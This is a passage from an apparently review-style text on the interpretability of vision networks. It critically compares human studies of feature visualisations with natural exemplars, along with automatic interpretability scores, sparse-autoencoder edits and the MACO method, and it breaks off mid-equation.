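People given feature visualisations were no better than people given natural exemplars at telling which part of an image drives a unit, although the causal argument predicts that they should be. For this method and these units, the experiment refutes the idea that synthesis gives people a large and special causal advantage.

The reported margins imply that the experiment could not reliably detect a difference of less than about 5 percentage points between two kinds of reference. Having references at all improved performance by only about 7 points. Because references help so little in this task, it can rule out a large difference between kinds of reference but cannot rank them finely.

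This also makes it hard to tell why the natural exemplars lost their lead. The online setting does not explain it, because natural exemplars still led by 19 percentage points when the same group repeated the earlier task on Mechanical Turk. The most obvious explanation is that both query images now come from one photograph, so participants can no longer pick the answer by its resemblance to the references. If so, resemblance accounted for a good part of the earlier lead. But the new task is also harder, and its small range of scores would shrink any real advantage.

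The patch is also a crude intervention. Its sides are 40% as long as the image's, so it covers about 16% of the area. In a photograph of a dog, a square that hides the eyes will often hide much of the face too. A participant who thinks the unit responds to eyes may then choose the same copy as one who thinks it responds to the whole face, even though feature visualisations are supposed to reveal this distinction. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the patch's fixed size and shape limit how precisely it can cover the relevant part, and suggest trying more complex interventions.

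### Editing photographs instead of covering them

Editing a photograph can change it more selectively than covering part of it with a patch, for instance by altering a bird's colour but not its shape. Two papers use such edits as the explanation of a unit. The person or model judging the unit sees how a real photograph changes as the unit's activation rises or falls.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts the optimisation from a photograph x₀ instead of noise:

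x* = arg max [ a(x) − λ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ]

f(x) stands for the activations of an early layer, and the second term keeps the edited image close to the original in the network's representation. The result exaggerates whatever in the photograph already activates the unit. The paper tested these edits on 50 units from one layer of InceptionV1, with just under 100 online participants in each condition. It focused on unusual cases where the photograph to be explained activated the unit strongly but had a very different representation in the network from the unit's top exemplar. Participants chose which of two image crops, both similar to that photograph, activated the unit.

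Participants were right in 58.4% of trials with the edited photograph, 55.9% with the top exemplar and 50.3% with no explanation. *Feature Accentuation* reports a significant advantage for the edits (p = .021), but the standard errors in the same table are about 5 percentage points, so a gap of 2.5 points would be unremarkable. The group with no explanation did best on 17 units, and the exemplar group on 14. The design also favours the edits because it selects photographs that the exemplar is unlikely to explain. The results are at most weak evidence that an edit helps with responses that the top exemplar does not represent.

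A much larger comparison appeared in 2026. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, study vision transformers, networks that divide an image into small tiles and compute a list of numbers, or vector, for each one. They train a sparse autoencoder on these vectors and then turn one of its features up or down:

h′ = h + (γ − 1)zw

Here h is the vector for a tile, z is the feature's activation there, and w is the direction in which the autoencoder's decoder moves the vector when the feature is active. Setting γ to 0 removes the feature, and setting it to 4 quadruples its activation. The researchers change only the tiles that account for most of the feature's activation, pass the result through the network's last layer and use a separately trained decoder to turn it back into a picture. In one example, photographs suggested that a feature concerned pale tail feathers,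 but it could also have concerned the tail's pose or whether the bird was flying. Turning the feature up made the tail whiter, suggesting that the feature concerned the tail's colour.

To measure whether such edits help, Gu and colleagues used pairs of real photographs that the network represents similarly overall but that differ strongly in the feature's activation. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, had to pick the photograph with the higher activation. No people took part. The model judged 5,000 pairs for each combination of four datasets and two networks, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. NABirds and CUB contain photographs of birds, and Cars contains photographs of cars. All the explanations in the table include the top examples, with a heat map showing where the feature is active.

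| Dataset and network | Top examples alone | Top examples and edits | Top and low-activation examples | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds, DINOv3 | 66.3% | 68.2% | 73.0% | 74.8% |
| NABirds, SigLIP 2 | 61.0% | 63.8% | 67.9% | 69.2% |
| CUB, DINOv3 | 64.3% | 65.4% | 70.3% | 71.4% |
| CUB, SigLIP 2 | 63.1% | 64.8% | 69.7% | 71.1% |
| Cars, DINOv3 | 67.4% | 68.4% | 73.2% | 74.3% |
| Cars, SigLIP 2 | 65.5% | 66.0% | 69.4% | 71.0% |
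| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.7% | 71.4% | 76.9% | 76.2% |
| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.8% | 72.3% | 73.5% | 73.9% |

Adding edits to the top examples improved accuracy in seven of the eight settings, by 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points. In the eighth, ImageNet with DINOv3, accuracy fell by 3.3 points. Most of the gains are small, but they are consistent on the bird and car datasets, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Edits should also be most useful on those datasets, because the photographs look alike and many properties occur together.

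Photographs with low activation helped more than the edits in every setting and don't need a decoder. The edits still helped in seven settings when the judge already had both kinds of photograph. Gu and colleagues therefore present the edits as a complement to real examples, and the experiment doesn't support replacing real examples with them.

The edits are also unreliable. When the researchers fed the edited pictures back into the network, the feature's activation had risen or fallen as intended only 64.4% of the time. The decoder is also a learned image prior, so some of the visible change may come from the decoder rather than the inspected network. GPT-5.6-Terra gained a little from these pictures despite these errors, but nobody has yet tested whether people would.

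## Nine networks and harder questions

Borowski and colleagues had compared natural and synthetic references on one network, with query images from the two extremes of the activation ranking. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the same task on nine image networks, and for two of these they also used less extreme query images.

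They mainly asked whether larger networks and datasets produce units that people find easier to understand. There was reason to expect this, because networks trained on more data make decisions more like those of people and so may rely on features that people recognise. A larger network also has room to give each feature its own unit, which would reduce superposition. They found no such benefit, but their results also show whether the advantage of natural exemplars extends beyond InceptionV1.

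### The networks and their units

The smallest network was GoogLeNet, the InceptionV1 of the earlier studies, with 6.8 million parameters. The largest was ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network with 89 million. ResNet-50, the wider WideResNet-50 and the deeper DenseNet-201 represented other convolutional designs, and ViT-B represented vision transformers. To test the effect of more data, the researchers added versions of ResNet-50 and ViT-B trained with CLIP, which teaches a network to match images with their captions. These versions were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. The ninth network was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples.

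For each network, the researchers drew a layer at random and then a unit from that layer. Drawing from all units at once would have favoured the later layers, which usually have more units. They left out the very first convolutional layers, whose filters a person can inspect directly. In most of the convolutional networks, they drew from convolutional layers, normalisation layers (which rescale activations) and the outputs of larger blocks. In GoogLeNet, they used only the last layers of each module, as in the earlier studies. In the transformers, they used only the feedforward layers, which process each tile separately.

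They chose the number of units with a pilot study in which they and other members of their laboratory judged units from GoogLeNet and the robust ResNet-50. The two networks differed by about 10 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 15. The researchers considered a difference of that size large enough to matter in practice, and calculated that detecting it reliably would take 86 units per network. They also wanted 30 answers per unit, which keeps the standard error of a unit's score below 10 percentage points:

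√(p(1 − p)/30) ≤ √(0.25/30) ≈ 0.09

The researchers chose 84 units because, with 40 trials per person, that number requires exactly 63 participants. The experiment can therefore detect large differences between networks, but it provides much less information about any single unit.

The participants were experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and each saw one network and one kind of reference. They practised on at least five trials, then did 40 main trials and five easy catch trials, with feedback throughout. They got much more practice than participants in the group's earlier online repeat, who did nine main trials. As in the first study, they saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating references.

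Zimmermann and colleagues collected 133,310 responses on 767 units from more than 1,900 people. Only 76,000 responses passed the quality checks, which excluded people who missed more than one catch trial, rushed, took far too long or nearly always chose the same position. Another 10,570 were excluded only because the person had already taken part. Discarding 43% of the data is drastic, but the same rules applied to both natural and synthetic references. The scores describe attentive participants, and less careful people would probably do worse.

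### Making synthetic images for different networks

Researchers had developed the standard feature visualisation method mainly on GoogLeNet, so using the same settings for every network would have given GoogLeNet an advantage. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the best settings varied between networks and, in extreme cases, even between two units in the same layer. They therefore set the two most important ones, the number of optimisation steps and the weight of the diversity term, automatically for each unit.

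The optimisation ran for at least 2,500 steps and stopped once the gradient, averaged over a long window of steps, was no longer shrinking. To set the diversity weight, the researchers went through the following steps:

1. They recorded the highest and lowest activations that any image in the dataset produced.
2. They made visualisations without the diversity term and checked that these activated the unit more strongly than any photograph.
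3. They set the weight to 1 and multiplied it by 10 until the images no longer matched the strongest photograph.
4. They narrowed down the limit in six further steps, each halving the remaining range, and kept the largest weight that still passed.

Making one set of images took 2 to 90 minutes on a graphics card. The procedure guarantees that every synthetic image, in every network, activates its unit at least as strongly as the best photograph.

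This makes the comparison between networks fairer, but it doesn't make the images as helpful as possible. The search always picks the largest diversity weight that the activation allows, without checking whether a person can interpret the result. Borowski and colleagues had suspected that the diversity term partly caused the poor synthetic images of early layers. If they were right, this procedure could make the problem worse for some units.

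The two vision transformers had no synthetic condition because the usual method did not produce visually coherent images for them. Ghiasi and colleagues had published a version for transformers that seemed to produce intelligible images, but one of its steps adds large-scale noise to the picture. Zimmermann and colleagues considered this effectively a random search for activating images, and without the noise the pictures became unintelligible again. The comparison of natural and synthetic references therefore covers only the seven convolutional networks.

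### Natural exemplars did better on all seven

With natural exemplars, people were right in about 80% of trials for every network. The paper shows the individual scores only in a bar chart, but Colin and colleagues quote 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. After they correct for a flaw in the task, ViT-B/32 scores higher than ResNet-50. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant. None of the newer networks beat GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt and ViT did worse.

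Feature visualisations were less helpful than natural exemplars on all seven networks. In a later plot of the same data, average scores with synthetic images range from roughly 55% to 75%. The finding by Borowski and colleagues therefore extends beyond InceptionV1, the network for which the synthetic images had been designed.

Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower synthetic scores, while their natural scores showed no such trend. The units of better classifiers may be harder to visualise. But the researchers adapted only two settings of a recipe developed for GoogLeNet, so the synthesised images may also have become worse as the networks became less like it, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

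The study also compared the two kinds of reference unit by unit. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 when two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The middle column relates each unit's natural score to its synthetic score. The last column relates each layer's average natural score to the layer's depth. Asterisks mark significant correlations.

| Network | Natural and synthetic scores | Natural score and depth |
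|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.37* | 0.28 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.27* | 0.09 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 0.11 | 0.39* |
| WideResNet-50 | 0.46* | −0.16 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.31* | −0.09 |
| ViT-B | not tested | 0.26 |
| CLIP ViT-B | not tested | 0.64* |

The correlations in the middle column are modest at best. When people understand a unit well from photographs, they often misjudge it from synthetic images, and the reverse also happens. Noise explains some of this, since each score comes from about 30 answers and many synthetic scores lie close together. Still, a unit that is easy to read in one kind of picture may be less clear in the other. Depth was a useful guide only in the two CLIP networks, where later layers were easier to understand.

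Zimmermann and colleagues also looked for properties of the activations that would predict which units people understand. They tested whether units that are easy to understand respond at one clearly defined place in the image, and whether they respond to only a few images. Neither property was reliably related to the scores.

With natural exemplars, participants were more often right when they were very confident, for almost all networks, but with feature visualisations this held for two networks at most. People looking at photographs therefore have some sense of when to trust their judgement, which people looking at synthetic images mostly lack. In practice, this may matter as much as the lower accuracy with synthetic images, because people inspecting a network are usually not shown the correct answer.

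### A network trained to resist adversarial examples

Synthetic images may do badly because the optimisation, despite the random shifts and rotations, still finds speckle that activates the unit but means nothing to a person. The robust ResNet-50 is a test of this explanation.

Adversarial training addresses the problem in the network itself, by teaching it to classify adversarial examples correctly. Afterwards, fewer invisible changes to the pixels have a strong effect. The optimisation should then have to raise the activation through larger, visible patterns, so the resulting images should be more coherent and less noisy. Earlier researchers had reported such an improvement, but they had not measured whether it helped people predict activations.

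People did substantially and significantly better with synthetic images from the robust ResNet-50 than with those from the ordinary one. On synthetic references, the robust network significantly outperformed every other network except GoogLeNet. But Zimmermann and colleagues found that natural exemplars were still far more helpful than synthetic images, even for the robust network.

Susceptibility to adversarial patterns therefore seems to explain part of why synthetic images help people less than dataset examples do. The evidence is indirect, because adversarial training changes the network's features as well as the pictures made from them, and the robust network's features may simply be easier to draw. Adversarial training also doesn't help someone who has to inspect an existing network, because the clearer pictures would show the features of the retrained network instead.

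### Less extreme query images

Borowski and colleagues had planned to test pairs of query images with more similar activations. Zimmermann and colleagues did this for ResNet-50 and its CLIP version.

In the standard task, the researchers ranked ImageNet's training images by activation, set aside the top 180 as possible references and took the strongly activating query images from the next 20. They chose the weakly activating images in the same way from the bottom. For the harder versions, they kept the references at the extremes but moved the query images towards the middle of the ranking. At the 95th percentile, for example, 5% of images activate the unit more strongly than the strongly activating query image. The weakly activating query image moves up from the bottom by the same amount.

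The training set contains about 1.28 million images, so the percentiles translate into these approximate ranks:

| Difficulty | Strongly activating query image | Approximate rank |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | just below the references | 181 to 200 |
| Medium | 99th percentile | 12,800 |
| Hard | 95th percentile | 64,000 |
| Very hard | 85th percentile | 192,000 |

Between easy and medium, the query image falls from the top 200 to behind more than 12,000 others, although the change in percentile is small and Zimmermann and colleagues describe it as a very slight increase in difficulty. The "easy" images are extremely rare, and even the "very hard" ones activate the unit more strongly than most of the dataset.

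With natural exemplars, accuracy for almost every unit fell sharply at the 99th percentile and continued to fall as the query images became less extreme. How far a unit's score fell had little to do with its score in the easy task, so people may seem to understand a unit well at the extremes but be unable to predict its ordinary behaviour.

Accuracy was worse with synthetic references, falling close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers tested them at only one harder level, the 95th percentile, and only for ResNet-50. These feature visualisations had helped people recognise photographs that activated the unit exceptionally strongly, but were almost no help with photographs that were merely in the top few per cent.

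Because of a mistake, only 63 of the 80 units were common to all the difficulty levels. The researchers repeated the analysis with those 63 and found the same rapid decline.

The decline has two plausible explanations, with different consequences for an inspector. One is that the references show only what activates the unit most strongly. Suppose the top photographs for a unit all show a dog's face from the front. At the 95th percentile, the unit might be responding to a dog in profile, a fox or a patch of fur, and the references would not have prepared the participant for any of these. If this is the reason, adding examples from further down the ranking should help.

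The other possibility is that the feature is less visible in the query images. A photograph at the 95th percentile may contain only a faint or partial version of it, and the other query image may contain a little of it too. Even someone who knows exactly what the unit responds to could then find the choice difficult, and extra references would help less. In this experiment the references always came from the extremes. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving people references from the same part of the ranking as the query images.

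Whichever explanation is right, an inspector who looks only at extreme examples has good evidence about very few inputs. A score of 80% in the easy task does not mean that the person can predict the unit's response to 80% of photographs. This applies to both kinds of reference, although natural exemplars are still somewhat useful beyond the extremes.

### The check for a single peak

The harder task would be unfair if a unit responded to different things at the top of its range and slightly below it. For example, a unit might respond very strongly to a few hundred photographs of clocks and moderately to thousands of photographs of wheels. People who saw only clocks as references could not know that the unit also responded to wheels. Zimmermann and colleagues reasoned that the distribution of such a unit's activations would have several peaks, with a small one at the high end.

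They plotted the activations of 15 randomly chosen units and found one peak in each, with a smooth decline towards the extremes. From this they concluded that the easy and hard query images probably reflect similar behaviour, and that the harder task is therefore fair.

The check is reassuring about obvious cases but supports little beyond that. All 15 units came from GoogLeNet, while the difficulty test used two versions of ResNet-50. A few hundred images among 1.28 million would be almost invisible in such a plot. A polysemantic unit that responds to clocks and wheels can also have a single peak if its activations for the two overlap. The distribution shows only how often each activation level occurs, so finding out whether image content changes between levels requires looking at the images.

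If the content does change, the test may not fairly measure how well people use their references. It still shows a risk in inspection, because someone examining an unfamiliar unit doesn't know in advance whether its strongest examples are typical of the rest.

### Replacing the participant with a similarity measure

Such experiments are expensive. The researchers paid participants about 12,000 US dollars, and testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would have cost about 25,000. They therefore released the responses as a dataset, *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), so that others could develop automatic measures and check them against human answers. It contains each person's choice, confidence and reaction time, and the query and reference images. Responses that failed the quality checks are in a separate file. The first release had more than 120,000 responses, and the final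 version has all 133,310.

In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel used the dataset to develop such a measure, the Machine Interpretability Score. A program does the same task as the participants, but decides only by how similar the images look. It measures similarity with DreamSim, which compares the representations that several vision networks compute for two images. DreamSim's developers tuned it to match human judgements of which images look alike.

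For a query image q and a set E of nine references, the program averages the nine similarities to obtain s(q, E). It then calculates how much more the query image resembles the strongly activating references, E⁺, than the weakly activating ones, E⁻:

Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

If q⁺ is the correct query image and q⁻ the incorrect one, the probability of a correct choice is:

p = σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])

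The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5, and α controls how quickly the probability moves away from 0.5. Suppose the correct image has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while the incorrect image has 0.4 and 0.5. Then Δ is 0.3 for the correct image and −0.1 for the incorrect one, so p is above 0.5. The unit's score is the average of p over 20 such trials. The researchers fitted only α to human answers, using 5% of the units in the dataset.

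The correlation between average human and machine scores was 0.98 across networks and difficulty levels, and 0.80 across individual units. The researchers estimated that noise in the human scores would limit any measure to about 0.82 on the unit comparison. Two older similarity measures did as well as DreamSim at comparing networks but much worse at comparing units, with correlations of about 0.5 and 0.7.

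Zimmermann and colleagues then tested the score on units that no participant had judged. They selected the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units from each of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and recruited 236 people to judge them. As predicted, people did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between. The correlation across the new units was 0.85.

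This success bears on the objection that natural references have an unfair advantage. The program doesn't identify what a unit responds to and can't separate a cause from something that merely accompanies it. It only compares whole images, yet it reproduces human scores almost as well as the noise allows. People may be doing much the same thing, but the correlation can't prove it. Images that share a feature also tend to look alike, so someone who had identified the feature would often find the same trials easy.

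With no participants to pay, the researchers scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. GoogLeNet again scored highest, and networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. In the human experiment, GoogLeNet's units came only from the ends of its modules, while those from other networks included units from normalisation layers, which tend to score lower, so GoogLeNet's lead may have come from the choice of layers. The larger sample removes this doubt, because GoogLeNet kept its lead when the researchers included nearly all of its layers.

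However, a feature can score highly without being meaningful. An untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. Its average score peaked after the first pass through the training data, then fell as the network became more accurate. The researchers suspect that the network first learns simple features, such as colours and shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder for people to recognise.

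They also tried the score on sparse autoencoders, with mixed results. For a GoogLeNet layer that scored 0.91, the autoencoder's features did about as well as the original units. For a ResNet-50 layer that scored 0.85, the autoencoder's features scored up to 0.92.

All these results use natural exemplars as references. For feature visualisations, the researchers checked only whether the program could reproduce each network's average human score, and the correlation was 0.95 without retuning. The program also scored lower with synthetic images, averaging roughly 55% to 70%, which suggests that their unfamiliar appearance contributes to their poor results. But the researchers reported no correlation across individual units for synthetic references and did not test new units with them. There is good evidence that the score can find units that people can understand from photographs, but not that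 it can find units for which a synthetic image would help.

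## A control experiment that questions the protocol

Borowski and colleagues introduced a task in which participants see both strongly and weakly activating references, and Zimmermann and colleagues extended it to nine networks. Some of the first participants said they used the weakly activating references to rule out a query image. In 2026, Colin and colleagues measured how well people can do the task this way, then proposed two tasks that can't be solved by elimination.

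### Answering by elimination

Colin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a trial in the style of the nine-network study. The strongly activating photographs have no obvious common feature, but the weakly activating ones make it clear that the unit does not detect corn. A participant can answer correctly by rejecting the query image that resembles the weak references, without any idea of what the unit responds to.

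The Machine Interpretability Score, the automatic measure that reproduces people's answers well, allows the same shortcut. If both query images resembled the strong references equally, the program would still select the one less similar to the weak references.

To measure the effect, Colin and colleagues reran the task for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, replacing only the strongly activating references. The new references were photographs ranked around 25,000th out of 50,000, which should reveal little or nothing about the feature. If the task measured only what people learn from the strong references, accuracy should have dropped to 50%. Instead, participants were right in 60.0% of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32.

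The weak references are a more likely cause of this than the query images alone, because people who saw no references in the first laboratory experiment scored close to 50%, although that experiment used a different network. The result for ViT-B/32 is less certain than it looks, because its confidence interval starts only 1.3 points above chance and the test treats all trials as independent, even though each participant contributed 40 of them.

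The original studies treated the scores as a measure of whether people know what activates a unit. People who answer by elimination are using real knowledge, since corn does not activate the unit, but knowing many things that leave a unit inactive is a poor substitute for knowing what activates it.

### How much to subtract

Colin and colleagues subtract each network's control score from its original score:

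| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in the control | 62 | 46 |
| Trials in the control | 2,480 | 1,840 |
| Original accuracy | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy in the control | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| 95% confidence interval for the control | 58.1% to 62.0% | 51.3% to 55.9% |
| Original minus control | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |

ResNet-50 had the higher original score, but ViT-B/32 scored further above its own baseline, so measuring each network against its baseline reverses their order. Colin and colleagues conclude that raw scores from this task are not comparable across networks.

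The reversal depends on how one makes the correction. Subtraction assumes that elimination adds the same number of correct answers however well people understand the feature. People might instead fall back on elimination only when they fail to recognise the feature. Let k be the proportion of trials in which they recognise it, and b their accuracy in the remaining trials, for which the control gives an estimate. Their overall accuracy is then:

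p = k + (1 − k)b, and therefore k = (p − b)/(1 − b)

k is 0.23/0.40 = 0.575 for ResNet-50 and 0.264/0.464 = 0.569 for ViT-B/32, so the two networks have nearly equal values. The paper does not include this calculation.

The data are also too noisy to rank the two networks in either order. The original gap in raw accuracy was only three points, and the 83% was read off a bar chart, so it could be off by about two points in either direction. The control therefore does not establish that ViT-B/32 is easier to understand.

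The two corrections also give a range for how much the shortcut inflated the original scores. Subtraction puts the inflation at 10 points for ResNet-50. If people eliminate only when recognition fails, replacing elimination with pure guessing would lower the score from 83% to about 79%. Under both corrections, people keep most of their margin above chance.

### The lead of natural exemplars

The control used only photographs, so it doesn't directly test the comparison between natural and synthetic references. But elimination may favour the natural condition. If the weak references are photographs of corn and the wrong query image also shows corn, the match is obvious. A synthetic image optimised to lower the unit's activation is less likely to contain recognisable corn, so people who see synthetic references may find it harder to rule out the wrong query image.

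Elimination cannot explain all of the photographs' advantage, because Borowski and colleagues found that photographs helped more than synthesised images even when participants saw one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones. The advantage was larger with nine strongly and nine weakly activating images. Elimination may have contributed to that difference, but participants also had more strongly activating images to learn from.

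The control therefore gives more reason to doubt the absolute scores than the finding that natural exemplars help more. This is an inference from two studies of different networks, neither of which tested it. A direct test would repeat the control with synthetic images as the weak references.

### Exemplars that show one pattern

Some of the same researchers had already noticed the shortcut in *Local vs distributed representations* (Colin, Goetschalckx, Fel and colleagues, 2024), a study of whether people do better with exemplars of a single pattern than with exemplars of a unit. The paper appeared in a journal in 2026 as *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*.

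To separate the mixed exemplars of polysemantic units, the researchers took the 300 photographs that activated a unit most strongly and collected the activations of the unit's whole layer in a matrix A, with one row per photograph. They then approximated this matrix as a product of two smaller ones:

A ≈ UV, with no negative numbers in U or V

The ten rows of V are patterns of activation across the layer, and U gives the strength of each pattern for each photograph. Together the patterns form a *dictionary*, which serves the same purpose as the features of a sparse autoencoder. The researchers kept the pattern that was strongest for the largest number of the 300 photographs and ranked photographs by it to choose the reference images. They did this for 80 units of ResNet-50 and tested people on both the units and the patterns with the usual task.

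| Experiment | Participants analysed | Correct with exemplars of units | Correct with exemplars of patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: standard task | 138 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II: weak references matched by category | 133 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III: as II, with some synthetic references | 122 | 74.1% | 80.0% |

People did significantly better with exemplars of patterns than with exemplars of units in all three experiments, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. Part of the difficulty people have with natural exemplars therefore comes from what the exemplars illustrate. The size of this effect is uncertain, because the advantage was no longer significant (p = .16) under another rule for choosing one of the ten patterns.

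They also caution that the task measures how visually coherent a set of images is, which they consider only a loose proxy for understanding. Photographs that produce similar activations across a whole layer often look alike, so exemplars of such a pattern could raise scores simply because they are easier to match.

In Experiment II, the researchers tried to block elimination. They searched the 400 photographs with the lowest activations for ten that had the same mix of ImageNet categories as the strong references. Where they found too few, they used broader categories, up to three levels higher in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning.

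Scores for units fell by only 2.6 points overall, which was not statistically significant, but the drop was large in the network's deepest block. Units there often respond to particular kinds of object, so their strong and weak references tend to show different things. After reviewing the results and the trials, the researchers concluded that their matching had only partly worked. The small overall drop is therefore weak evidence that elimination matters little.

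Experiment III replaced four of the nine photographs on each side with feature visualisations made with MACO, the frequency-based method of Fel and colleagues. People did significantly worse than in Experiment II (p < .001). This suggests that the feature visualisations helped less than the photographs they replaced, but it does not prove that the synthetic images confused people, because they also had fewer photographs. In the patch experiment of 2021, by contrast, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images had worked as well as photographs alone.

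### Clicking on a feature and describing it

The 2026 paper replaces the choice between two query images with two tasks. In one, participants see a new photograph and click where they think the feature is active. In the other, they write a short description of the feature and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Neither task includes weakly activating references.

Colin and colleagues score each click against a heat map of the feature's activation in the photograph. They compute the map with RISE, which repeatedly hides random parts of an image and records how the activation changes. Some maps have one small bright spot and others are bright nearly everywhere, so the value at the clicked point means little by itself. They therefore score the click by comparing that value with the map's average.

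Let p be the proportion of pixels whose value is no higher than the value at the click, and p_μ the proportion whose value is no higher than the average. The score s is:

s = 0.5 × p/p_μ, if p < p_μ

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p_μ)/(1 − p_μ), otherwise

Suppose a feature is active in one small area, so that 80% of the pixels have below-average activation and p_μ is 0.8. A click on a pixel at the 90th percentile scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1/0.2 = 0.75, and one at the 60th percentile scores 0.5 × 0.6/0.8 = 0.375. A click on a pixel of exactly average activation scores 0.5 on any heat map, which Colin and colleagues define as chance level.

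Random clicking has an expected score of 0.5 only if half of the pixels are below the average. Clicks on pixels below the average score 0.25 on average, and clicks on pixels above it score 0.75, so the expected score is 0.25p_μ + 0.75(1 − p_μ), which is 0.35 in this example. Random clicking therefore scores lower when a feature is active in a small area.

The click task may also have a shortcut. Colin and colleagues chose features that matter for classifying photographs, and such features will often be on the main object. A participant might do well by always clicking on the main object, without understanding the feature, much as the main-object rule worked in the patch experiment. A group that saw no references would show how well this strategy works, but the study did not include one.

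The researchers score the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. They measure plausibility by using CLIP to score how well a description matches small crops from the nine exemplars, taken where the feature is most active. Unrelated descriptions and crops score about 0.19. They measure agreement by how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are.

Neither measure tests the description against the network being inspected. If a unit responds to eyes and everyone writes "a dog's face", agreement will be high. Plausibility may be high too, because the crops may well include much of the face. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that plausibility is a proxy, and that there is no reliable way to check a description in words against the networks.

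A good description also doesn't guarantee good predictions. Chiaburu and colleagues asked 16 people to describe two sparse autoencoder features and then predict how active each would be in different parts of new photographs. Most people correctly identified branches and water, but their predictions had average correlations of only 0.51 and 0.63 with the true activations. Two features are too few to generalise from, but the gap is a reason to test people's predictions as well as their descriptions.

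### Results for six vision transformers

Colin and colleagues used both tasks to compare six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B learned from labelled images. The other four are foundation models, trained on broad data for many uses. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text.

For each network, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer. They picked 559 photographs from a wide range of ImageNet categories and, for each photograph, selected the three features that contributed most to its classification. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per network. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 participants who passed the quality checks.

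| Network | Click score, out of 100 | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored lower on clicks, plausibility and agreement than ViT-B, which is about the same size. Models that were better at classifying or segmenting images did not tend to score higher. To check whether the results depended on the particular autoencoders, the researchers also trained a second one for each network from a different random start and found matches for between 50% and 84% of the features. Counting only the matched features changed no click score by more than 3.3 points and left both supervised networks ahead.

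The best predictor of a network's scores was how focal its features were, meaning how concentrated their activation was in a small part of the image. The researchers measured this with an index that is 0 when a heat map is uniform and 1 when all the activation is in a single pixel. Across the six networks, the index correlated at 0.91 with click scores, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. Guessing cannot easily explain the correlation with click scores, because random clicks score lower on focal features.

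Six networks are too few to separate focality from everything else that differs between them. *Does human-alignment benefit interpretability?* made a closer comparison and found that a version of DINOv2 adjusted to match people's judgements of similarity was significantly more interpretable than both the original and DINOv3. The adjusted network's features also tended to be more localised, though less visually rich. This is consistent with focal features being easier to understand, but the adjustment also changed other properties of the features.

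### When people are confident and wrong

Participants were most confident about DINOv2, with an average rating of 3.68 out of 5. Yet DINOv2 had the lowest scores for clicks and agreement and the second lowest for plausibility. Participants apparently drew interpretations from its exemplars that felt clear to them but other people did not share.

Zimmermann and colleagues had found that people looking at natural exemplars were more often right when they were very confident. The two findings are compatible because that study compared answers about the same network, while this one compares averages across networks. Someone may be able to tell which features of DINOv2 they understand best and still overestimate how well they understand DINOv2 as a whole. The averages are close together, between 3.38 and 3.68, so the safest conclusion is that confidence is weak evidence of which network is easier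 to understand.

### Three kinds of evidence at once

We cannot tell from these scores whether the synthetic images or the natural exemplars helped. For each feature, every participant saw the same MACO feature visualisation, the same nine natural exemplars and a heat map for each exemplar. The instructions warned that the computer-generated image might look bizarre, and participants may have ignored it and relied on the photographs. They may also have relied mainly on the heat maps, which would be most useful for focal features because the marked area is small. Both tasks would work with any one of these aids alone, so researchers could separate the aids' effects by giving each aid to a different group, as Zimmermann and colleagues did in the patch experiment.

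## Making synthetic images more natural by fixing their frequency content

Colin and colleagues showed their participants feature visualisations made with MACO (magnitude constrained optimisation). Fel and colleagues presented this method at NeurIPS in 2023 as a way to get readable images from large modern networks, including vision transformers, for which Zimmermann and colleagues could not produce coherent ones. Fel and colleagues suspect that synthetic images have helped people less than dataset examples partly because they look unrealistic. MACO makes them more realistic in their mix of coarse and fine detail.

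### Magnitude and phase

The older method from *Feature Visualization* adjusts a complex coefficient, z = a + ib, for each of the waves that make up an image. The same coefficient also has a polar form:

z = re^{iφ}, with r = √(a² + b²)

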